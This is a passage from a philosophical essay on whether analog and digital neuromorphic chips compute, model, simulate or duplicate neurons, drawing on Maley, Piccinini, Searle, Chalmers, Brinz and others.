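Philosophers also disagree about what makes a representation analog. One group says it is continuity. Nelson Goodman gave this view an exact form in 1968, which Papagiannopoulos (2018), in *Computing, Modelling, and Scientific Practice*, explains with a pressure gauge. If every position of the pointer stands for a different pressure, then between any two positions there is a third that stands for another pressure. Goodman calls such a scheme dense. No measurement, however precise, can determine exactly which pressure the gauge indicates. The gauge is digital if gaps divide the dial into separate regions and every position within a region means the same thing.

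John Haugeland defined digital devices as those that can read and write their symbols perfectly, and analog devices as those that can do so only approximately.

Because people can read the same gauge either way, Papagiannopoulos concludes that the distinction between analog and digital depends on how people read a device as well as on its physics. A computation is analog if the readings of its inputs and outputs and of the changes inside the device are both dense, digital if neither is, and hybrid if only one is. The published version, *Computing and modelling* (Papayannopoulos 2020, with the author's name spelled differently), keeps the two kinds of representation. By this standard, DYNAP-SE2 is a hybrid when its user treats the membranes as continuous but only counts the output spikes.

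The rival group, which includes David Lewis and Corey Maley, says that analog representation depends on size. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, calls a representation analog if the amount of some physical property specifies the quantity it represents, and that amount consistently rises or consistently falls as the quantity increases. In a thermometer, for example, a taller column of mercury means a higher temperature. By this definition, a clock hand that ticks is as analog as one that sweeps, because a larger angle means a later time in both.

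Digital representation uses digits instead. In binary, nine is 1001 and ten is 1010. When a register goes from nine to ten, the third voltage from the left rises, the last one falls and the other two stay the same, so nothing in the register gets bigger overall.

Maley and Haugeland disagree about whether quantities that change in steps can be analog. Maley's best example is a rotating switch from the era of analog computers, which could put out 9.6 volts, then 7.5, then 2.1, with nothing in between. Haugeland considered such devices digital, like a stack of silver dollars that a croupier counts by height. Maley replies that engineers could connect the switch directly to other analog parts, whereas a truly digital part would have needed a converter.

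The synapses of BrainScaleS-2 turn 6-bit weights into current pulses of proportional height. When a weight goes from 31 to 32, every stored bit flips, from 011111 to 100000, but the pulse gets only about 3% taller. The pulse is analog in Maley's sense because its height increases with the weight, but someone who defines "analog" by continuity would call it digital because it has only 64 nominal heights.

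Maley's history shows that a definition based on continuity leaves out parts of machines that everyone called analog. Papagiannopoulos objects that definitions based on analogy between a quantity and its physical representation have trouble explaining why Charles Babbage's calculating engine, with its toothed wheels, was digital. But each wheel stood for one decimal digit, so Maley's definition seems to classify the engine correctly too.

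### A membrane, a spike and a register

The membrane voltage in the example is analog on both accounts, provided it represents something and the user reads it as continuous. Maley's definition also covers the logarithmic capacitor voltage on the DYNAP chips, because that voltage rises whenever the model's voltage does and the definition doesn't require the two to rise in proportion.

A spike is harder to classify, because several of its features can carry information. Its address is a binary number and therefore digital, but its timing and rate are different. The neuron in the worked example fires 36 times a second with a steady input of 20 mV and 72 times a second with 30 mV. Maley regards such a firing rate as a typical analog representation, and gives examples of neurons whose rates represent the angle of an elbow or the loudness of a sound.

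If the user counts spikes for 100 ms, the same two inputs give counts of 3 and 7. The count isn't continuous, since it can't be 3.5, but a higher count still means a stronger input. It resembles a tally, in which four strokes stand for four. Maley accepts that a tally is both analog and digital, though digital only in a degenerate sense, since it has no place values and can't express fractions.

| What carries the information | By continuity | By magnitude |
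|---|---|---|
| Membrane voltage | Analog | Analog |
| Height of a synaptic pulse on BrainScaleS-2 | Digital | Analog |
| Number of spikes in 100 ms | Digital | Analog, and digital in a degenerate sense |
| Address of a spike | Digital | Digital |
| Voltage stored in a Loihi register | Digital | Digital |

Taken alone, each bit of the Loihi register is an analog representation in Maley's sense, because a higher voltage stands for 1 and a lower one for 0. The number as a whole is still digital, because the same high voltage adds 1 in one position and 8 in another.

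The definition of "analog" affects arguments about minds. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a computational functionalist could still deny that digital machines can be conscious, by holding that consciousness requires analog computation. A device with 64 voltage levels might meet that requirement in Maley's sense of "analog", but not if the word means continuous.

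### Computation and its medium

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account defines physical computation without mentioning representation. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) summarizes it as the view that a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to process its inputs by a medium-independent rule. A rule is any mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs. It is medium-independent if it depends only on certain differences in what is processed and not on any other physical properties, so mechanical, electronic and magnetic devices could all follow it.

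The neuron circuit seems to qualify. Its spike timing depends on the amount and timing of the incoming current, not on the chip's colour. A water tank could follow the same rule if it leaked in proportion to its water level and flushed whenever the level reached a mark.

Maley objects that a door lock would also qualify as a computer. A cylinder lock responds only to the heights along the key's edge, whatever the key is made of, and its purpose is to respond to them. Lawn sprinklers and torque wrenches would be computers by the same reasoning.

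Piccinini could avoid this by counting only rules that someone has defined in abstract terms, as engineers do for digital logic. But neurons don't come with such definitions, so the brain would not compute, and Piccinini thinks it does. A neuromorphic chip such as BrainScaleS-2 could meet this condition, because its designers started from written equations. Still, it would be odd if a silicon neuron computed and a living one that followed the same equation did not, just because someone wrote the equation down before building the silicon one.

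Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that spike trains are medium-independent partly because silicon circuits can produce them. Maley answers that this shows only that spikes can occur in different materials. People make corkscrews from different materials too, but Piccinini himself regards corkscrews as medium-dependent.

Maley rejects medium independence altogether for analog computers. A digital computer represents 29 as 11101, which leaves open how the machine stores those five digits. An electronic analog computer represents 29 as 29 volts, or some fixed multiple of that, so describing the representation also specifies its physical form. *The Physicality of Representation* (Maley, 2021) describes this as a collapse of two of the levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr, representation and physical implementation, into one.

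A defender of Piccinini could reply that the capacitor and the water tank still share an equation, and that this equation describes the computation. Maley could accept the shared equation and say that the two devices represent its variable differently, one by voltage and the other by height. The disagreement is then mostly about how much detail a description of a computation should include, not about what either device does.

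*The case against medium independence* (2024) argues that a medium-independent system never uses all the processing potential of its material, so a brain under pressure to save energy should be expected to exploit its own physics. Mead's case for analog chips is similar. The argument gives a reason to expect medium-dependent processes in brains, but it does not show that neurons work this way.

Maley's own proposal makes representation a requirement again. On this view, a system computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations and responds only to the properties that represent something. The differential gears in a car let its wheels turn at different speeds in a bend. Mechanical analog computers used the same kind of gears to add numbers. Maley holds that the gears computed only in those computers, because their rotation represents nothing in a car.

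This rules out the lock, but it requires a theory of what makes something a representation, and nobody has a complete one. Maley accepts that it also means a machine built to shuffle meaningless symbols by the rules of a Turing machine doesn't compute.

### Spikes as a third kind of signal

Piccinini thinks that neurons compute, but that their computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analog. *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (Piccinini and Bahar, 2013) uses strict definitions, on which analog computation requires continuous signals and digital computation requires strings of digits. *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (Piccinini, 2021) explains why neurons fit neither definition. Their signals consist mostly of all-or-none spikes, so they aren't continuous. They aren't strings of digits either, because what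 matters about the spikes is their frequency or their fairly exact timing, which are not features of a string of digits.

If this is right, a mixed-signal chip involves three kinds of signal. On DYNAP-SE2, the membrane voltages are continuous, and the 24-bit words that carry the spikes are strings of digits. The pattern of spike times, which one neuron passes on to the next, is neither continuous nor a string of digits. No clock on the chip divides time into slots, so the pattern can't be written out exactly as a row of ones and zeros.

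TrueNorth's spikes can be written as a string of digits, because the scheduler stores a row of them for each time step and a spike's position in the memory determines what it does. They are therefore digital by Piccinini and Bahar's definition, even if they look like a neuron's spikes on a plot. BrainScaleS-2 is a borderline case. Its spikes leave at multiples of 8 nanoseconds, so someone could write them as a string too, but the slots are so short compared with the neuron's time constants that the string would be almost all zeros, and few users would read the spikes that way.

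Piccinini and Maley disagree less than they appear to. Piccinini writes that brains are analog computers under Maley's definition of analog computation. The two define the term differently and need not disagree about how any neuron works.

### Circuits that stand for something else

The word "analog" referred to an analogy before it came to mean the opposite of "digital". *On the nature of analog computing*, a post to a mailing list for historians of computing, attributes this point to the historian Charles Care and adds that engineers later borrowed the word for continuous signals.

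The analogy was usually an equation shared by the machine and the system it modelled. Vannevar Bush's differential analyser, built at MIT in 1931, solved differential equations with rotating parts. In a simplified version of its integrator, a small wheel rests on a turntable that rotates at constant speed. The farther the wheel is from the centre, the faster it turns. If an operator moves the wheel in and out to follow a changing quantity, the total number of turns gives the integral of that quantity. A capacitor likewise integrates current, and its charge corresponds to the number of turns.

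Lord Kelvin had worked out in the 1870s how to make integrators solve an equation, by feeding the output back to the input. For the worked example, an engineer would first rearrange the equation:

dv/dt = (input − v)/τ

An adder subtracts v from the input, another component divides the result by τ, and an integrator turns this rate of change into v. But the adder needs v before the integrator produces it. Kelvin's solution was to connect the integrator's output to the adder, which forces the two values of v to agree at every moment. Adding a comparator and a reset makes this circuit a spiking neuron. The analog neuron on a chip is in effect a small analog computer permanently wired for one equation.

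In an electronic analog computer, a voltage could represent the position of a weight on a spring, although nothing in the machine moved. An engineer could change a setting and watch the imaginary weight bounce differently. Maley quotes a 1967 textbook's claim that "we are not solving equations, we are modeling systems".

An analog circuit models a neuron only if someone uses it to represent the neuron; sharing an equation isn't enough. A cup of coffee cools roughly as a membrane voltage decays, but it isn't a model neuron. A neuron also resembles the circuit as much as the circuit resembles the neuron, yet nobody would say that a cortical neuron models a capacitor.

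Papagiannopoulos distinguishes analog computing from testing scale models, which people easily confuse with it. To study the lift on an aircraft wing, an engineer can put a scale model of it in a wind tunnel. The engineer needs to know which quantities matter, such as air speed and viscosity, but not the equation that connects them. If the model is half the size of the wing and the air is the same, doubling the wind speed keeps the Reynolds number, a ratio that characterises the flow, unchanged. Measurements on the model then apply to the real wing. An analog computer can simulate the same airflow, but only after someone has supplied the equation.

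BrainScaleS-2 belongs with the analog computer because its designers began with the AdEx equations. If real neurons have a mechanism that those equations leave out, the chip won't reveal it, whereas a scale model can show effects that nobody had calculated. Farquhar and Hasler's neuron is a little closer to a scale model in a wind tunnel, since its transistors share some of the physics of ion channels. But they also chose their circuits to match known behaviour, and they had no ratio like the Reynolds number to guarantee that results would carry over to a cell.

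### The governor and the pothole

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's governor to show how a device could behave intelligently without computing. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The arms then drop and the valve opens again. Speed and arm angle influence each other continuously, and equations for how they change together seem to explain everything the governor does.

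An analog neuron with an adaptation current reduces its own firing rate much as a governor limits an engine's speed, so if the governor doesn't compute, perhaps the neuron doesn't either.

Piccinini and Bahar agree that the governor isn't a computer. Maley quotes them as saying that a control system can work without converting its signals into an internal medium used only for computing. Most neuromorphic chips would count as computers by this criterion, because they convert sounds or images into spikes before processing them. But Maley points out that the mechanistic account's official definition doesn't mention conversion. The governor does compute by that definition, because its operation depends only on speed and angle and its purpose is to regulate the engine.

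The example reflects a worry that too many physical systems would count as computing. A resistor's voltage equals its current multiplied by its resistance. If obeying an equation were enough to count as computing, every resistor would be a multiplier, and a pothole filling with rain would be an integrator. Saying that a brain computes would then not distinguish it from these systems. Piccinini excludes the pothole because it has no purpose, and Maley excludes it because the water doesn't represent anything.

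This worry is a good reason to reject the weakest definition of computing, under which everything computes, but it doesn't show that the neuron circuit fails stricter definitions. Describing the circuit with equations of motion also doesn't rule out describing it as computing, because every computer obeys such equations.

### One chip on three occasions

Suppose a mixed-signal chip sorts sounds into three categories in the morning and runs a model of a small piece of cortex in the afternoon. In the evening, its users leave it on without recording anything, and random spikes from a generator on the chip keep its neurons active.

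| Occasion | Computes, for Piccinini? | Computes, for Maley? | Computes, for Papagiannopoulos? | Models a brain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running the cortical model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running with no user | Probably | Depends on what makes a voltage a representation | No | No |

In the morning, the membrane voltages represent something about the sounds, such as how much evidence has built up for one category, rather than the voltages of living cells. In the afternoon they do represent the voltages of living cells, so the chip both computes and models. Analog machines have often done both. The MONIAC, which the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949, represented the flow of money through the British economy with flowing water. People could use it either to show how the economy worked or to solve the equations that described it.

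A chip might be left running on random input after its designers leave for the evening, when nobody will look at the result. Piccinini could say that it still computes, because it presumably keeps the purpose its designers gave it, as a calculator does. But Maley would have to decide whether a voltage in the chip still represents something.

Papagiannopoulos would say that the chip doesn't compute, because computing is something people do with the help of machines. On this view, even Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't compute by itself when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because people had to interpret its electrical activity as chess moves. The view fits the history of slide rules and astrolabes well. But a computational functionalist can't adopt it as a theory of the computing that produces consciousness, because a brain would then need someone to interpret it before it could be conscious.

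Whether the circuit computes or models can therefore change during the day, even though the circuit stays the same. Whenever one neuron receives the steady input from the worked example, its capacitor reaches 300 mV after 27.7 ms, apart from noise. Running the same tasks on Loihi would lead to the same entries in the table, although no physical quantity in Loihi follows the curve of the membrane voltage.

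If such a physical quantity is enough to instantiate the neuron's dynamics, then the analog chip instantiates them on all three occasions, even in the evening, when it may be neither computing nor modelling, but if instantiation also requires ion channels, the chip never instantiates them.

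## Simulation, duplication and instantiation

Whether a silicon neuron needs ion channels to have a neuron's dynamics depends on which of the neuron's properties matter. Philosophers have long argued over the same point about whole minds. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) held that a computer doesn't understand anything just because it runs the right program, and that people who think otherwise confuse simulation with duplication. As he pointed out, a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He argued that to build a machine that understands, engineers would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever it is about brains that produces mental states.

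Some critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In reply, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and operates a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and once he has turned them, an answer comes out in Chinese. Neither the man nor the pipes understand it. For Searle, the pipes reproduce only the "formal shadow" of the neurons' activity.

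Searle's argument is about programs, and it doesn't rule out thinking machines. He accepted that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that one with different chemistry might. An analog neuron circuit doesn't run a program, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. But Searle never worked out which causal powers matter for thinking, so we can't conclude from his argument whether the circuit has them.

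### Properties that depend only on organisation

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, replied that a running simulation is a physical system whose parts affect one another, not just a formal description. He calls the pattern of these effects the system's causal topology, which doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this topology.

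Most properties aren't organisational invariants, which are properties shared by all systems whose parts interact in the same causal pattern. Digestion isn't one, because metal parts could interact in the same pattern as the parts of a stomach without breaking down any food. Being a hurricane isn't one either, because a hurricane needs air. A good enough simulation has the organisational invariants of its target and only simulates the other properties. If mental properties are organisational invariants, as Chalmers argues from a thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips, then a good enough simulation of a mind is itself a mind.

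The simulation's parts must also respond correctly in states that never occur, as in the functionalist reply to the idle voltage clamp. A system of 1,000 parts with ten possible states each has 10^1000 overall states, and the match must hold for all of them. Chalmers uses this requirement to answer Searle's later claim that, under a suitable interpretation, a wall could count as running a word processor.

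On a neuromorphic chip, one neuron might fire only when two others fire within a few milliseconds of each other. This is a fact about organisation, unlike a neuron's having a voltage of −70 mV, and it can hold on DYNAP-SE2, on Loihi or in a brain. Chalmers also considered whether minds might depend on continuous quantities. He thought a discrete simulation would be good enough, because background noise in the brain would swamp differences in the tenth decimal place. But his argument concerns how precise a quantity has to be. A noisy voltage still changes continuously, so someone who thinks continuous change itself matters could accept his point about noise and still doubt that a discrete simulation is enough.

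### Models, simulations and duplicates

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Johannes Brinz tries to make Searle's idea of duplication precise enough to apply to neuromorphic chips. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Synthese* in 2026.

Brinz considers three things that duplicating the brain's causal powers could mean. Duplicating all of a person's causal powers is too demanding, since it would require an exact copy, including the person's memories. Building something that belongs to the natural kind "brain" is also too demanding, since an artificial heart seems to duplicate a heart without belonging to the natural kind. Brinz settles on duplicating the powers relevant to a given phenomenon, and uses scientific models to identify them.

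On this account, a model is a mathematical structure with two interpretations. One links the variables to measurable properties, and the other links changes in the variables to the causal processes that produce them. The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, describe two quantities that rise and fall in cycles, with one lagging behind the other. They become a model of an ecosystem when the quantities are taken to be predator and prey populations and the changes are attributed to hunting and breeding.

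Two models can share their equations and variables and still describe different processes. Kepler's and Einstein's accounts of planetary motion give nearly the same orbits, but in Einstein's account a planet follows the curvature of space and no force pulls it.

The definitions follow from this:

- A system simulates a target, relative to a model of it, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states.
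- A system duplicates the target, relative to that model, if its measurable properties share the structure of the mathematical states, are the properties that the model names, and change through the processes that the model names.

Every duplicate is therefore also a simulation. An analog neuron could both simulate and instantiate a neuron's dynamics, and it would then be a mistake to treat the two as alternatives.

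Brinz illustrates the definitions with a model of a forest fire. A grid of cells represents the forest, with 0 for empty ground, 1 for a tree and 2 for a burning tree. At each time step, burning trees become empty ground, and trees next to a burning tree catch fire. There are at least three ways to run the model.

A computer can store each cell in two memory capacitors. Both are empty for bare ground, one is charged for a tree, and the other is charged for a burning tree. Students can instead put candles on a large chessboard, then light and remove them according to the rules. They can also set out matches close enough together that each one lights its neighbours.

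| System | Follows the model's states | Has parts that burn | Fire spreads through heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Yes | No | No |
| Candles | Yes | Yes | No, the students spread it |
| Matches | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the matches duplicate the forest fire. They do so whether a student sets them out to study the model or is just playing with them, because duplication requires only that the model describe the matches correctly.

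The matches don't follow the model's time steps, so they fit it only roughly. No real system fits its model perfectly, so Brinz allows a margin of error that depends on how accurate the model needs to be. The mismatched analog neuron that fires at 31.5 ms instead of 27.7 ms is about 14% late, so it would pass with a margin of 15% but not 5%. Loihi comes much closer, at 28 ms, but no amount of accuracy would make it a duplicate relative to a model whose variable is a voltage.

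A duplicate also has to be the kind of thing the model describes. Relative to the forest-fire model, a fire in Germany duplicates a fire in Portugal, but Germany doesn't duplicate Portugal. Similarly, a neuron circuit on DYNAP-SE2 might duplicate part of a neuron even if the whole chip, which includes routers and memory, doesn't duplicate part of a brain.

### A model with ion channels and dopamine

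For a detailed brain model, Brinz turns to one that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008. It has a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. With two differential equations for each neuron and four for each synapse, that makes just over two billion equations. A cluster of 60 processors was enough to simulate it. Brinz derives six conditions for a duplicate:

1. It has very many parts with the capacitance, voltage and current of neurons, and others with the corresponding properties of synapses.
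2. The neuron-like parts have spiking voltages.
3. The dynamics depend on the transport of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. Those parts show both short-term and long-term plasticity.
6. The parts have the right connections.

Neither kind of chip is a duplicate by this standard, because none of the chips discussed here transports ions or contains dopamine. The analog chips come closer to duplication, since BrainScaleS-2 has a capacitor whose voltage spikes, while the digital Loihi has only numbers that represent such a voltage.

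Brinz points out that separate devices already meet most of the conditions. In 2020, for instance, researchers connected an organic device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. But no existing device comes close to meeting all six.

The third condition is less secure than it looks. Izhikevich and Edelman deliberately avoided proposing specific causal processes for their equations. Brinz takes the ion channels from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, on the grounds that the neuron equations are a less computationally demanding version of it. That is reasonable, but someone could also interpret the same kind of equation more minimally, as describing a capacitance that gathers charge from an input current and loses some of it through a leak.

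On the thinner interpretation, a BrainScaleS-2 neuron duplicates a living neuron's leaky integrate-and-fire dynamics, within some margin of error and after rescaling time and voltage. A DYNAP-SE2 neuron still does not, because the quantity that follows the equation in that chip is a current, and the capacitor voltage varies with the logarithm of that current. So for the same equation, one analog chip's neuron can count as a duplicate while another's does not, depending on what the equation's variable stands for.

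### A model of computation

It might be enough to duplicate the brain's computations without duplicating its biology. Brinz treats computation as medium-independent, so an electronic AND gate and a magnetic one duplicate each other relative to the model of an AND gate. But a model of computation can also require a particular structure, so a machine with one tape doesn't duplicate a machine with two, even if both compute the same results.

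The neural model in this case is a simple artificial network, with no spikes. Each neuron's activation is

a_j = φ(Σ w_ji x_i)

where the x_i are the activations of the neurons that feed into it, the w_ji are the weights of the connections, and φ is a fixed function. A duplicate needs a measurable property for every activation and every weight, and the property must rise and fall in proportion to the value. Connected neurons and synapses must also act on each other directly. One simple duplicate is a teaching device made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys, in which the levers' displacements are the activations and the positions of the pulleys are the weights.

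Brinz argues that digital hardware fails because it stores values in a code, so, as in Maley's binary register, nothing in the memory grows in step with the number. In the common 32-bit format, the code for 0.5 contains six 1s, the code for 1 contains seven, and the code for 2 contains only one. If a charged capacitor stores each 1, doubling a weight from 0.5 to 1 charges one more capacitor, and doubling it again leaves only one charged.

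Analog hardware can instantiate neural dynamics if its synapses are memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through them. If a voltage represents an activation, the current through a memristor equals that voltage multiplied by the memristor's conductance, which acts as the synaptic weight. Currents that meet on one wire add up to the weighted sum of the activations.

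In this circuit, the weight is proportional to the conductance, since doubling the weight means halving the resistance. Brinz says that the weight corresponds to the resistance, but the argument works just as well with this correction.

The neurons on the analog chips DYNAP-SE2 and BrainScaleS-2 are good candidates for duplicates, but their synapses and connections are doubtful ones. Neither chip has memristors, and both store their weights in digital memory. The current pulses on BrainScaleS-2 are proportional to the weights, but they exist only when a spike arrives. Both chips also rely on digital routers to connect their neurons.

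### Do coded values count?

One could object that a group of 32 capacitors might have the higher-level property of representing 0.93, much as a gas has a temperature even though no single molecule does. This property might also rise and fall just as the model requires.

Brinz answers that temperatures have a natural order, from colder to hotter, that is the same on every scale, whereas the order of bit patterns comes from a coding standard. Under another standard, the pattern that now represents the larger of two numbers could represent the smaller one.

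Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that symbolic computation exists only relative to a conscious agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states, so it isn't an intrinsic physical process. On this view, manipulating symbols can simulate consciousness but not instantiate it, although a machine might be conscious because of its physical constitution.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) accept that labels are conventional, so one voltage trace could stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock prices. But they separate a state's label from what the state does. Engineers choose to call a high voltage 1, but the device determines whether that voltage opens the next gate.

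Loihi stores each neuron's voltage as a pattern of bits, and the chip's adder and comparator give these patterns an order that doesn't depend on a reader. Suppose two neurons have no leak, fire when their voltage exceeds 960, and have stored voltages of 900 and 950. An engineer who adds one unit at a time will need 61 additions to make the first neuron fire and 11 to make the second fire. The counts would be the same if everyone agreed to read the bits backwards.

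Brinz counts properties that scientists measure indirectly as measurable, so the number of additions seems to qualify. Brinz could reply that this number shows only how the neuron would respond, whereas a capacitor's voltage is a quantity that is there now. That difference is real, but medium independence doesn't require such a quantity. Shared structure doesn't either, since Loihi's adder combines bit patterns just as addition combines numbers. A functionalist who identifies computations by what their states do has no reason to accept this extra requirement. It is harmless as a definition of "duplicate", but using it to argue that digital chips can't perform the brain's computations assumes the conclusion.

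The requirement excludes binary notation and any other code in which a digit's value depends on its position, but it doesn't exclude all digital hardware. A designer could store a weight from 0 to 63 in 63 memory cells and charge as many cells as the weight, so that twice the weight would mean twice the stored charge. This would waste a lot of memory, since binary needs only six cells, but every cell would still be digital. Brinz also lets the frequency of spikes represent an activation, and Loihi's neurons have spike frequencies too.

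Brinz also argues, without relying on codes, that the capacitors representing two connected neurons in an ordinary computer are in no closer causal contact than those representing two unconnected neurons, so the hardware lacks the network's structure. This objection applies more strongly to a processor that fetches every neuron from the same memory than to µBrain, where each digital neuron has its own circuit. Sharing circuits may therefore matter more than storing numbers in binary.

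### Virtual neurons and miscounted ones

Chalmers has also argued that virtual objects really exist. If so, a simulated neuron might have a real virtual voltage, and reading it from memory would count as measuring it. Brinz replies that this can't help with biological duplication, because a virtual voltage isn't a voltage, as Chalmers concedes. For computational duplication, Brinz relies on doubts about whether virtual events can cause anything, and on an argument by the philosopher Claus Beisbart. Beisbart argues that a calculation can't determine which virtual objects exist, because the same calculation could give rise to virtual trees on fire or virtual patients with an infection.

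Beisbart's argument is convincing about trees but less convincing against computational duplication, where a model requires only some property that changes in the right way. If we can leave open whether a variable is a voltage or a magnetisation, we can do the same for whether it is a virtual tree or a virtual patient. The doubt about causes also seems misplaced for a stored number, because whatever a virtual voltage is, the charges that encode it in Loihi affect whether the chip sends a spike.

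Brinz cites SpiNNaker2 as evidence that existing technology meets the first condition for a brain duplicate, but by Brinz's own definitions its neurons are mere simulations. The paper says that SpiNNaker2 comprises up to 10 million "hardware neurons", about as many as a zebrafish has. The title of the source it cites, however, refers to 10 million processor cores. These cores run neurons as software, at roughly 1,000 neurons each, so a system of that size would have about 10 billion virtual neurons and no dedicated neuron circuits.

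The mistake doesn't affect the definitions, but Neurogrid would have been a better example. It has a million analog neurons on one board, the same number as in Izhikevich and Edelman's model.

### From simulation to implementation

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, place two relations, implementation and intrinsic realisation, between simulation and duplication. A system implements a computation if its physical states go through the right transitions for all the relevant inputs. It intrinsically realises the computation if those states are also real distinctions within the system, which affect how it behaves and responds. Duplication also requires the relevant physical constitution.

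Loihi appears to realise its own update rule intrinsically, since the difference between 900 and 950 affects when a neuron fires. Kanai and Ma claim that if consciousness depends on a certain kind of organisation, then a simulation with that organisation is conscious, and anyone who disagrees must say which structure is missing. They don't claim that any present digital system has the organisation needed.

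Seth uses some of the same words differently in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He uses "simulate" to mean describing a mechanism as a computation and running that computation on a digital computer. Implementing the mechanism means rebuilding finer physical details, for example through neuromorphic engineering or synthetic biology, with a physically identical copy as the limit. Whether a simulation or an implementation realises, or instantiates, some further property such as consciousness is a separate question. A simulation is guaranteed to do so only if computation is enough for that property.

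Seth doesn't think the line between simulation and implementation has to be sharp. An analog computer or a physical model can simulate a system, and the more of the system's own causes the simulation includes, the closer it comes to an implementation. An implementation at the right level of detail would realise consciousness by definition, but nobody knows what that level is.

Brinz's account gives a yes-or-no answer, at least once the margin of error is fixed, while Seth's allows degrees. The two are compatible because each of Brinz's answers is relative to a model, and models can include more or less detail. The table shows which of five descriptions of a neuron are true of each of three chips.

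| Description | BrainScaleS-2 | DYNAP-SE2 | Loihi |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes certain other neurons fire, at roughly the right times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has a stored whole number that changes by a fixed rule at each time step | No | No | Yes |
| It has a physical quantity that continuously follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation | Yes, approximately | Yes, when its output current is large enough | No |
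| That quantity is the voltage on a capacitance | Yes | No, it is a current | No |
| Ions flow through channels in its membrane | No | No | No |

Instantiation is relative to a description in this sense, but once someone has chosen a description, an engineer can use an oscilloscope or read the chip's memory to check objectively whether the chip fits it. The purpose can also limit which descriptions are suitable. A surgeon who needs an artificial heart has to use a description that includes pumping blood, so a heart printed from human tissue that can't pump won't do, however accurate its anatomy.

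Analog chips have an advantage over digital ones when the description of the brain includes a continuously changing quantity, or charge that builds up and leaks away, but leaves out ions and chemistry. If the description includes only which neurons make which others fire, there is no reason to prefer analog chips, and if it must include ion channels, neither kind of chip satisfies it.

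## What sharing one circuit among many neurons does to causal structure

Two chips can each have a neuron A that makes a neuron B fire, but through very different intermediate steps. Suppose A is the neuron from the worked example, with a steady input of 20 mV and a threshold of 15 mV. B is the same except that its input is 14 mV, so it would never fire on its own. Each spike from one neuron raises the other's voltage by 2 mV.

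B then fires with every second spike from A. One spike takes B to about 12 mV, and the next takes it past the threshold. When B fires, its spike makes A start its next interval 2 mV higher, so A fires again after 25.6 ms instead of 27.7 ms. A digital chip with a 1 ms step produces the same pattern, with intervals of 25 and 28 steps.

In the first version of the hardware, neurons A and B each have their own analog circuit, and a wire runs between them in each direction. When A fires, its comparator sends a pulse that adds charge to B's capacitor. If this takes B past its threshold, B's comparator sends a pulse back to A. Both capacitors keep charging and leaking whether or not either wire carries a pulse.

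In the second version, A and B are virtual neurons in one digital core. The shared circuit updates A and, if A fires, puts a spike for B in the scheduler. The same adder and comparator then update B, counting any earlier spike from A that is now due. A's record doesn't change while the circuit updates B.

A still causes B to fire in the shared version. If an engineer lowers A's stored voltage, A's next spike comes later, and B's may too. But sharing adds a common component that the model doesn't have. If the shared comparator fails, both neurons stop firing, whereas in the analog pair A keeps firing every 27.7 ms even if B's comparator fails.

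### Separate places for separate states

Searle's claim about the wall and the word processor relies on being free to choose how to interpret the wall. With the same freedom, someone could take a counter that goes from 1 to 100, map each count to a pair of voltages for A and B, and say that the counter is running the network.

In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) quotes a remedy Chalmers suggested in 1996, which is to require that each variable's value depend on a different limited region of the hardware. The counter doesn't meet this condition because no part of it varies with A's voltage alone. According to Shiller, Chalmers didn't fully endorse the condition. He called it only the easiest way to keep the variables independent, and he hesitated to rule out systems that otherwise seem to compute.

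Virtual neurons do fairly well on this test. The condition concerns where a state is, not what changes it, and on TrueNorth each neuron's record has its own place in the core's memory. The only difficulty comes during an update, when A's new voltage exists briefly in the adder before the controller writes it back, and B's voltage passes through the same wires a few microseconds later. At the end of every time step, though, the two voltages are in separate places. An ordinary computer is more likely to fail, because it can move a variable from one part of memory to another while a program runs.

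In 2024, the philosopher Wanja Wiese defended a stricter kind of condition, drawing on the free energy principle, a theory of how living systems maintain themselves. Wiese's condition requires causes to flow through an artificial system as they do through the conscious system it imitates. In the model, A and B act on each other, as they do in the analog pair. But in the shared core, every influence passes through the update circuit. A full TrueNorth core can have 65,536 connections in the model, but a diagram of what physically changes the voltages would look like a star, with one circuit in the middle and 256 records around it.

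Real analog chips don't match the model's diagram perfectly either. The pair above has direct wires, but on DYNAP-SE2 a spike from A would go through a digital router that other neurons also use. One could treat the router as a complicated wire, since it carries spikes without calculating any neuron's voltage. The update circuit in a digital core is harder to treat as a wire, because it calculates each neuron's voltage in turn.

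### Enbrainment inside a core

Shiller, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is interested in a broader property called enbrainment. A system is enbrained to the degree that specific pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of its algorithm. In a highly enbrained system, the same components do the same job from moment to moment, no component does many radically different jobs, and the components work only for that system throughout its life.

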